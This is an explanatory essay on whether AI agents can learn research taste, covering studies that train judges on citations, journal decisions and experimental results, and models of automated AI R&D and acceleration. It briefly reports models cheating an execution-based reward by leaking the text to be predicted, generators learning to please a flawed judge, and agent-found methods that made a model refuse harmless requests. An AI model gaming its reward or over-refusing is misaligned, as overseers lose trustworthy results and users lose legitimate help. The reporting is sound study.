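By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that may lead an agent to stop revising too early.

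### What does a fast, reliable score replace?

Wen and colleagues question whether automated researchers need taste at all if they can try enough different ideas. Their argument is strongest when testing an idea takes few resources and the test is accurate.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's ideas are good and it tries 150, while 20% of a skilled researcher's ideas are good and the researcher has time to try only five. With a perfect test, the agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one good idea ($1-0.98^{150}$), compared with 67% for the researcher ($1-0.8^5$). Now suppose that the test always passes good ideas but also passes 5% of bad ones. An idea that passes is then good 83% of the time if it came from the researcher, but only 29% of the time if it came from the agent, because a smaller share of the agent's ideas were good to begin with. Without any test, the agent has no good way to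 choose among its 150 ideas.

Agents still need judgement when they are given a score to improve. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access try to train a small language model in fewer steps. People set the task and the measure, and the agents chose what to change in the training recipe. The original recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of that gap, Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. Prime Intellect found that the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method.

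The table compares the feedback that agents had in five of the projects with the human work used to judge them.

| Project | Feedback during the work | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision (Wen and colleagues) | Unlimited scores; training runs under two hours | Two people tuning known methods for a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Model faults (Chen and colleagues) | A score after about 30 minutes of training | Untested ideas, up to eight hours each | Agents ahead on all seven faults compared |
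| Faster training (Prime Intellect) | A count of training steps | The human record | Up to 81.7% of the gap to the record |
| New training technique (Owen and Bye) | A score that repeated runs could raise by luck | A successful published technique | 15% of its gain at best |
| Unpublished questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | AI reviews, but no score | Papers that took months | Two rejections |

The agents did best where they could get a reliable score quickly. But the human work they were compared with also gets more demanding further down the table, from a week of tuning to months of original research. The agents might have looked much worse in April if the researchers had spent six months on the problem. The evidence therefore suggests that a quick, reliable score matters, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the score explains.

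The cleanest test would be to repeat one project with the score hidden. TasteVal's developers did something similar, but with only four tasks, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the drop they saw. Any answer may also change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and that they are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too.

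Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in this kind of research to shift from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. People would then still do much of the problem selection, since whoever designs a score decides what counts as progress. It's easy to design a bad score. When Chen and colleagues had agents work towards a single benchmark of harmful requests, the methods that closed most of the gap also made the model refuse harmless requests, and some of the resulting models answered as few as 6% of the harmless ones. Those models would have done well on the agents' score, but Chen and colleagues had added a separate check for excessive refusals before the search began.

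## Can a model be trained to judge which research matters?

Reinforcement learning has taught models to prove theorems and write working code. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method needs a program that can check the attempts, and no program can check whether a laboratory picked the right problem.

Researchers have therefore trained models on substitutes, such as citations, journal decisions, the choices of individual scientists and the results of experiments. The expected value of a direction depends on $V$, the value of success, and $p$, the chance that the idea works. Citations and journal decisions are evidence about $V$, or at least about what a field thinks it is, while experimental results are mostly evidence about $p$.

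### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues, who define taste by expected citations, started with 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and picked the paper it expected to have more citations. It made eight attempts at each pair. An attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and training strengthened or weakened it according to how it compared with the other attempts:

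$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all eight give the same answer, the model learns nothing from the pair.

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, at picking the more cited paper from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, a gap too small to show which model is better, and it scored higher in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%). The test pairs were fairly easy, since one paper always had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. GPT-5.4's training data may also have revealed which papers had become famous.

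Tong and colleagues showed the model each pair of papers in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times, so guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero. The smallest model they trained rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that improvement must have come from learning to ignore the order. Some of the larger models' improvement may have come from this too.

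Training also raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on later papers, from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025, and the gain was about the same on papers published after the base model's release. But those papers had had only seven to nineteen months to collect citations, so the test measures early attention more than lasting influence.

Transfer to other fields was weaker. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, while the version trained on every field reached 81.2%. Part of the gap could be because the computer science version had about a tenth as many training pairs. The main training data included no biology papers, and on 160 pairs of them the fully trained judge got only nine more right than the untrained model.

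### What else do citations measure?

Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, journal prestige, and network effects more than research quality. A paper on a fashionable topic has more potential readers to cite it, and a useful dataset may collect thousands of citations from people with no interest in the question behind it.

Tong and colleagues' controls partly address this. The judge never sees a list of authors. In one test, each of 541 pairs contained two papers by the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and from the same three months. In another, each of 245 pairs contained two papers on very similar topics. Training still improved the two main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so they had learned to do more than pick famous professors and popular topics.

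The controls can't remove every confounder. For example, one of a professor's papers may have had a better-known co-author or more publicity than another. Abstracts also usually report results, which someone choosing a research direction doesn't have yet.

The judge also did well, scoring 88.5%, when Tong and colleagues replaced citations with ICLR reviewers' scores. This is some evidence that it had learned something about quality as reviewers see it. But the papers came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, which are much easier to tell apart than two respectable projects.

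### Learning from journal decisions

Editors decide whether to publish a paper before anyone can cite it, so their decisions are closer than citations are to the choice a researcher faces. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on these decisions in eight fields. They sorted journals into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theory, without the methods, results or names. The models had to predict from the pitch which tier of journal had published the article.

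The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model examples with the correct answers and makes those answers more likely. The models for management research were trained on 4,479 pitches, and the table compares them with other judges on 120 pitches from later articles.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average of 48 journal editors and board members | 36.2% |
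| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 models | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members, without ties | 41.6% |
| Four trained models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The trained models won by too large a margin for it to be luck, but the test favoured them. They had been trained on thousands of pitches labelled with the correct answers, while each expert rated eight with no practice. The leading models failed mostly by rating pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. A model that misuses the tiers like this could score terribly even if it ranked every pitch in the right order.

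Comparing two pitches at a time avoids this problem, and the gap between trained and untrained models was much smaller there. A trained GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the better journal in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before training. So the untrained models could already rank pitches fairly well, and much of what training added was knowledge of the boundaries between tiers.

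Accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models could still be using only superficial clues. Gong and colleagues reject this because untrained models score close to chance, but training could be what teaches a model which clues go with which tier. If top psychology journals favour certain topics or a certain style, a model could learn to recognise these without learning why a question matters.

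The models trained on management also did poorly in the other seven fields, averaging between 32.4% and 37.9%. If they had learned what makes a question important in general, they should have scored higher in those fields.

The trained models may still be useful for sorting submissions. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average across the eight fields. An editor could rely on the models' judgments of those pitches and read the rest more carefully.

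### Does it help to give reasons?

Reasoning first may not help models judge research, although it usually helps them solve mathematical problems. When Gong and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the right tier, it reached only 40.3%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reports a similar pattern for judging which of two ideas will work better. GPT-4.1 reached 77.0% after training on the answers alone, but 48.0% after training on its own reasoning, even though all of that reasoning had led to the right answer.

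Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, meaning that experts can exercise it but can't fully put it into words. Another possible explanation is that a model with poor judgement writes poor reasons, which make poor training material. The judge model in Tong and colleagues' paper reasons before it answers and does well, so reasoning isn't always harmful.

Written reasons can also mislead. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, one model gradually stopped giving reasons during training because only its final answers affected the reward. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A laboratory could not rely on explanations like these to learn why a trained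 judge preferred one project.

### Learning one researcher's judgement

Citations and journal decisions average the judgments of many people, but good researchers often prefer different research. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn a single researcher's preferences from 15 comparisons between proposals.

Their method begins with hindsight. By the time of training, researchers can often find out what became of an old proposal, including its results, its citations and the work that followed. The difficulty is using this information to train a judge that can assess proposals without it.

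One approach uses two language models, a student and a teacher. The student scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, using only information available when the proposal was new. The teacher reviews the student's mistakes alongside later evidence and rewrites the student's instructions. For example, if the student gave proposals high novelty scores merely because they were described as new, the teacher might add a rule that high scores need support from the literature. A screening step rejects instructions that reveal outcomes, and a revision is kept only if it improves the student's performance on other proposals. In use, the student works from its revised instructions, without the teacher or later evidence.

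The system then calculates how much a researcher would prefer proposal A to proposal B:

$$U = w \cdot x + \sum_r \alpha_r \phi_r$$

Here $x$ lists the differences between the two proposals' scores, and $w$ lists the weights the researcher gives the criteria. The remaining terms represent rules for special cases. Each rule has a strength $\alpha_r$ and a value $\phi_r$ that depends on how differently the rule applies to A and B. Suppose A is two points ahead on novelty and B is one point ahead on generality. A researcher who gives these criteria weights of 2 and 1 would choose A ($4-1=3$), while one who gives them weights of 1 and 3 would choose B ($2-3=-1$).

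The weights start from a general model of what researchers prefer, and the 15 comparisons adjust them. Fan and colleagues tested the system on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, with ten new comparisons each. The scoring gave more weight to comparisons the researcher felt sure about. The system scored 69.3%, the best competing method 64.2%, and a model with the 15 comparisons in its prompt 47.9%. The prompted model was at a disadvantage because an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two options were swapped. The formula guarantees this, but a prompted model's answer can change with the order.

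However, the general model scored 68.0% before it learned anything about the individual researchers, so personal adjustment added only 1.3 points, or roughly one comparison out of 70. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same proposals, so there are individual differences to learn, but this test gives very little evidence that the system learned them. There is also little evidence that the hindsight training helped. The system still scored 67.0% without it, and the reference answers for that training came from language models that had seen the later evidence, not from people.

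A trial with 20 researchers was more encouraging. The system and a prompted model ranked the same proposals, and where their rankings conflicted, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice in 68.4% of cases, excluding ties. Engagement meant inspecting, refining or adopting a proposal. Researchers may find a proposal interesting even if it isn't worth pursuing, so this measures interest more than judgement.

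### Learning from measured results

Predicting experimental results avoids the problem that people's tastes differ. After training on 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% on 1,585 newer pairs. In each of these, at least one idea was newer than the model. Before training it scored about 51%, which *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* treats as guessing. But an answer again counted only if it was right with the two ideas in either order, so the untrained model probably had some ability.

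The researchers checked for shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. They also had a model suggest hundreds of features the judge might rely on, such as complexity. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The judge therefore relied partly on such features, and it somewhat overrated complex and specialised ideas. On 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, it was right 21 times (64%), which is promising, but its true accuracy could be ten points higher or lower.

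The gains from training on results can also be limited to the field the model was trained on. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a small model trained on language-processing results scored 77.1% on pairs of ideas from that field, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other subjects, including speech and chemistry, both scored about 46%. Those pairs may have been harder, since GPT-5's score fell too, but the small model no longer had an advantage.

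Even a perfect judge of this kind could do only part of the work of choosing research problems. It could predict how many more totals the bookkeeping agent would get right with a new memory, but not whether the users would rather have fraud warnings.

### What happens when a model learns to please the judge?

A trained judge can also act as the reward for a model that proposes ideas. Tong and colleagues gave a generator a recent, highly cited paper and had it write eight follow-up ideas. Their judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

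$$r_i = \frac{b_i}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas, and $b_i$ is the number of other ideas that idea $i$ beats. An idea that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71.

After training, the generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Three other language models graded them by predicting which idea would have more citations, the same question the judge had answered during training. The result therefore shows that the generator learned to write ideas that language models expect to be cited more. When an untrained model served as the judge, the generator still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations.

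Tong and colleagues defend the graders by pointing out that they were right about 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But a judge can be accurate on ordinary papers and much less accurate on ideas that a model has written to please a judge. Suppose the judge's score for an idea is its true value plus an error, $J = V + e$, and that both vary independently along a bell curve. Picking the highest-scoring idea out of many tends to pick a large error along with a large value. If the judge picks the better of two random ideas with probability $a$, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

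$$\rho^2 = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

A judge that is right 77% of the time would deliver about 56% of its apparent gain, and one that is right 64% of the time would deliver about 18%.

Selection of this kind still yields a real gain. Training a generator on the judge's scores is riskier because it changes which ideas get written. If the judge slightly overrates complex ideas, as the one trained on experimental results did, the generator gets higher scores by making every idea more complex. The judge's errors are then no longer random, and its scores can keep rising while the ideas get no better.

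Tong and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this, because their graders may share the judge's errors. A better test would have researchers carry out ideas from before and after training without knowing which were which. Such work took roughly 103 hours per idea in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's trial, so testing 100 pairs would take about ten person-years. That is expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it.

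### Rewarding ideas with real experiments

Running each idea and measuring the result removes the need for a judge. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes an idea, a model writes the code, and the measured result becomes the reward. They used it on two tasks, improving a method for teaching a small model mathematics and speeding up the training of a small language model. They still had to guard against cheating, because several times during development models changed the design in a way that leaked the text to be predicted.

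Reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best one. On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, with ideas that failed to run counted as zero. The best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. On the other task, the generator increasingly proposed two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 near the end.

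The rewards were accurate, but they favoured the wrong thing. Suppose a safe idea scores 50% and runs successfully nine times out of ten, while an ambitious one scores 70% but runs only four times out of ten. Their average rewards are 45% and 28%, so training favours the safe idea. A researcher who can try ten ambitious ideas like this has a better than 99% chance that at least one will run. Training maximised the average reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$, but someone looking for a discovery cares about the best of $n$ attempts:

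$$\mathbb{E}[\max(R_1, \dots, R_n)]$$

Si and colleagues found that ideas the generator produced after longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, and that its reasoning became shorter during training. They briefly tried penalising ideas that were too similar to each other, without clear success.

Leaving the model unchanged and letting it read the outcomes of earlier experiments before proposing more worked better than training it with reinforcement learning. This search found a method that scored 69.4% on the mathematics task, up from 48.0% for the starting method and slightly above the best result from a Stanford class (68.8%). It also cut the training time on the other task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the reinforcement learning did, including Claude Opus 4.5, so the difference in results may not be due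 to the method alone.

### Will taste yield to training, or only repeat the past?

One view is that research taste is like other skills that people can't explain but models can learn from examples. Like taste, helpfulness can't be checked quickly, yet developers train for it by collecting people's preferences, training a judge on them and using its judgments as a reward. Gong and colleagues cite the economist David Autor, who expected machine learning to acquire skills people can't explain by learning from outcomes instead of explicit instructions. One piece of evidence for this view is that Tong and colleagues' judge improved steadily with more data and larger models. Training is also cheap, at about $10 per field for the smallest commercial model that Gong and colleagues used.

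But the comparison with helpfulness is imperfect, because a rater can usually tell whether an answer helped, while someone citing a paper or accepting it for a journal is guessing at its importance and may be wrong for decades. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a preference for small advances and dominant schools of thought. A model trained on what mathematicians worked on before 2026 would probably have given a low rank to the search for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture.

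Preferences also change. When Gong and colleagues trained a management model on decisions from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy on recent articles was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent decisions. The older model put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, perhaps because standards had risen since. It also had somewhat fewer training examples, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Much of what it had learned remained useful, since it still did better than the experts' majority vote.

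If editors start to rely on such judges, the problem could get worse. Journals' decisions would then partly reflect the judge's output, and a new judge trained on those decisions would learn the old judge's preferences along with the field's.

A judge can predict a field's choices well whether those choices are wise or merely consistent, so present results don't show whether it has learned to recognize valuable research or only what the field prefers. Testing judges on papers that the field overlooked at first would help to answer this. Researchers could train a judge on citations up to 2010, then give it pairs of papers that had attracted equally little attention by then, one of which became influential much later. A judge that had learned only the field's preferences should do little better than chance at picking the influential paper. The underlying language model would also have to be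 trained only on text written before 2010, because later text might reveal which paper became famous.

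## How much does the choice of direction matter to the pace of AI progress?

Even if nobody ever manages to train a model to choose research problems well, AI systems could still write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the problems. The pace of AI progress would then depend on how much of research consists of choosing, and on whether automating the rest can make up for slow or mediocre choices.

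### If people keep the choice of direction

The case for direction as the bottleneck rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a job gains when only part of it gets faster. If people keep a share $h$ of the work and the rest runs $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a laboratory's staff only choose the research directions, which was 5% of the work, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. Research then goes 6.9 times as fast. If the agents are a hundred times as fast, research goes 16.8 times as fast, and it can't exceed 20 times however fast the agents get.

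Choosing a direction becomes the main constraint only once the other work is very fast. When agents are 10 times as fast, doubling their speed raises the overall speedup to 10.3, while halving the time people take to choose raises it to only 8.3. When agents are 100 times as fast, doubling their speed gives an overall speedup of 18.3, while halving the choosing time gives 29. The two changes are equally useful when agents are 19 times as fast.

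The 20-fold ceiling assumes that people still do 5% of the original work. AI could reduce that share by helping people choose faster, even if it made none of the choices itself. The laboratory could also raise the ceiling by hiring more people to choose. The ceiling further assumes that every project needs the same amount of choosing, but if experiments are cheap, staff can have agents try all ten plausible directions instead of deliberating over which to pursue.

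*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a more general formula that allows for this. Let $L$ be the research capacity of the human staff, $\alpha$ the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$ a number from 0 to just under 1 for how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity can't exceed

$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

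If AI can do 95% of the tasks and $\sigma$ is 0, the ceiling is 20 times $L$, the same as in Amdahl's law. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the ceiling is 400 times $L$. Direction is therefore a tight bottleneck only if $\sigma$ is close to zero, and there is little evidence about its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to estimate how well experimental computing can replace researchers' labour, and calls it inconclusive. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats AI's effect on the pace of a field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

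Other obstacles could keep research well below the ceiling. A training run on the same chips takes just as long whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If half the original time went on waiting for such runs, and agents did another 45% of the work ten times as fast, research would be only 1.7 times as fast overall. Agents can also create work for people. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as agents wrote more code, and that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Having more options makes choosing among them harder, as well as slower relative to the rest of the work.

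### Is most progress scaling and fixing?

Anthropic's June 2026 essay argues that AI rarely advances through "eureka" moments, in response to the objection that people still do the part that matters most. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The essay says Claude is already very good at this work, so even if it never develops good taste, each researcher can steer much more work than before, and the gains compound.

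The best public evidence on this question comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. For METR (2026), Manish Shetty used Claude Code to sort the records by how hard the idea behind each one was to see. Shallow ideas included changing a setting or upgrading a library, and moderate ones took expertise to adapt a known technique. Deep ideas were new or came from an unexpected field, and breakthroughs were new research that others widely adopted.

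Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deep ideas and breakthroughs then multiplied that speed by only about 1.5. Without the deep ideas and breakthroughs, and if nothing else had changed, the record would have been about 2.1 minutes instead of 1.43.

But "if nothing else had changed" is a big assumption, because many shallow improvements use somebody else's deep one. One contributor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a new and sophisticated library that took little effort to adopt. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented during the contest for 1.6. A laboratory whose agents only imported and adapted ideas would do well as long as other people kept inventing them, but if every laboratory worked that way, the supply of new ideas would eventually run out.

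A contest run on a small model may also undervalue rare big ideas. Shetty cites research that found the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. A contest with a 124-million-parameter model can miss most of that benefit. The one clear breakthrough in the contest's early records was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

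A more basic objection to Anthropic's argument is that someone still chooses what to scale. When a large training run exposes twenty faults, someone has to decide which to fix and whether the approach is still worth fixing. Many of these choices come with quick feedback, so they call mostly for experimental taste, which models are acquiring quickly. But a laboratory decides what to put into its largest run only rarely and at great expense, and it can't run the alternatives to see what it missed.

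Faster execution can change which research directions are worth pursuing. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that when automation cuts months of implementation to days, it no longer makes sense to spend heavily on small improvements to approaches with obvious limits. Suppose a safe direction has an expected payoff of 10 and costs 2, while an ambitious one has an expected payoff of 30 and costs 25. The safe direction is better, with a net payoff of 8 rather than 5. If agents make both ten times cheaper, the ambitious direction is better, with a net payoff of 27.5 rather than 9.8. A laboratory that automated its work but stayed with the safe direction would get a little more than a third of the net payoff it could have had.

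Anthropic is probably right that AI can speed up research a lot without being good at choosing problems. Its argument gives less support to the claim that the choice of problems matters little, because a poor choice does more harm when more work follows from it.

### Taste as extra computing power

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in December 2025, treats taste as a multiplier on the computing used for experiments, much as TasteVal does. In this view, taste could keep progress going even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

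Taste can speed up research only if the quality of an idea can be partly predicted before it is tested. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) describes every possible design as a point on a landscape, with better designs higher up. If the heights are random, intelligence doesn't help, because the only way to find a high point is to test it. If neighbouring points have similar heights, or the landscape has some other structure, a good judge can skip most of the tests. The best experts and models in TasteVal made much faster progress than weaker ones with the same chip, so at least some of AI research has a good deal of structure.

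If AI's taste improves fast enough, the model can produce what the AI Futures Project calls a *taste-only singularity*. Each doubling in the speed of AI research then arrives sooner than the last because of better taste alone. Whether this happens depends on a race between taste and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ideas become twice as hard to find for every six points that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If taste doubles every $d$ points, then six more points multiply the speed of research by

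$$\frac{2^{6/d}}{2}$$

This is 0.84 if $d$ is 8, so research slows down. A fairly modest drop in $d$, to 4.6, raises it to 1.23, and research speeds up with every step.

The two values of $d$ come from Kokotajlo's settings of August 2026, in which taste doubled about every 8 points, and from TasteVal, in which the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the TasteVal figure into the AI Futures Model and ran 10,000 simulations, the share with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at practically every intellectual task, moved from mid-2030 (2030.5) to late 2028 (2028.9). The chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

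Jaffe and Sherburn rightly call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, although taste had doubled only every 15.7 points before December 2025. It also assumes that taste grows as fast in a laboratory running thousands of chips in parallel as it does on one chip with quick, clear scores. The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8.

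The most important assumption here is that problem selection, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves at the same rate as experimental taste. Suppose overall taste depends equally on the two and is the square root of their product. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and problem selection doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results are upper bounds if the parts of taste they didn't measure improve more slowly. The results could also be too low, for instance if laboratories aren't yet training their models for experimental taste and could get faster growth by doing so.

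Cunningham and colleagues ask a related question without giving taste a separate role. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in staff or chips. It requires

$$r \cdot e \cdot k > 1$$

where $r$ is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, $e$ is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort, and $k$ is how many points better algorithms yield. With their estimates of $r$ and $k$, each ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From what engineers report about the help they get, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9%. The loop would then have roughly 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it is getting stronger, and they warn that both the model and the data are very uncertain.

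Jaffe and Sherburn add experimental taste to this calculation as a second source of research effort. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to people, it becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. So even in the calculation most favourable to taste, the result changes greatly if people keep a substantial part of the work.

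AI that could do every research task, including choosing the problems, wouldn't be enough either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that new abilities only spread the same computing power over more tasks. They raise the limit that human labor sets on research, but research gets close to that limit only if effective computing power also grows, through more chips or more efficient algorithms.

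### Low apples and high apples

So far these models treat progress as one quantity, so an improvement from adjusting a setting counts the same as an equally large one from a new theory. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, think this hides something important. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the low ones, while people are slower but can reach them all. If a share $\lambda$ of the apples is within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

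$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples. A laboratory that spends nothing on people will always have at least 40% left, however much it spends on agents. The best plan is to use agents until the low apples get scarce and then go back to people.

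In this model, each new generation of AI causes a jump in progress, after which the old pace returns. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation improves the next by more than the previous one did. That can happen without people if there are enough improvements just beyond the current AI's ability, because each one found makes the next AI more capable. Acceleration therefore doesn't strictly require novel ideas until the easier ones run out, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

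Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar stall when AI speeds up only some parts of model training. If two necessary processes each take half the computing and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total computing needed falls by only about half. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then slow when the part AI helps least becomes the constraint. An agent that recognised this and switched to that part would postpone the stall, which is a fairly direct benefit of good problem selection.

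The early evidence fits the apple picture fairly well. By April 2026, the speedrun's official history credited AI systems with four records, each shared with a person, and Shetty classed none of them as deep. But these records looked much like the human records of the same period, and four are too few for a comparison. One of the systems, Station, also found that the training code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. Later, METR ran several models on the same contest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, though many only adjusted settings. The models could match people on the same budget only up to a few thousand dollars, while the human effort spent on the contest so far is worth an estimated $250,000. METR (2026) also warns that people mostly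 report AI's successes at such problems, which makes its contribution hard to estimate.

The apple model predicts that people will overtake agents if both keep spending, but newer AI models fit this prediction less well. On four TasteVal tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn compared total spending, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best experts at every budget they observed. However, the experts had only 40 hours of computing, and an expert with six months might still overtake Claude.

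Mathematics shows how quickly AI agents can progress to harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao comparing AI tools to jumping machines that could reach the tops of only the lowest walls in a mountain range. Within months, AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which no one considered easy. AI research may not follow the same path, because testing an idea can require a large training run, while checking a proof does not.

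Depth is also different from direction. An agent could choose an important problem and solve it with a simple change, or have a brilliant idea for a problem that hardly matters. The two overlap when an agent has to give up on a promising approach. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at refining an existing approach and worse at finding a very different one. Switching means accepting lower scores for a while, so an agent needs some reason other than the score to do it.

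### What do laboratories report?

AI labs' own reports give clearer evidence of faster work than of faster progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company suspects the real figure was somewhat lower.

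Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work people still do. One Anthropic employee says the models implement and test ideas about ten times faster than before. If work overall is four times faster, people must still be doing about 17% of the original work, and if it is twice as fast, about 44%. Anthropic puts direction-setting at less than 10% of the work. Most of what now slows its researchers is therefore probably something else, such as reviewing code, correcting agents or waiting for chips. Direction-setting may become the main constraint later, but these figures don't suggest that it is already.

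OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a day. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as its figures for code and experiments.

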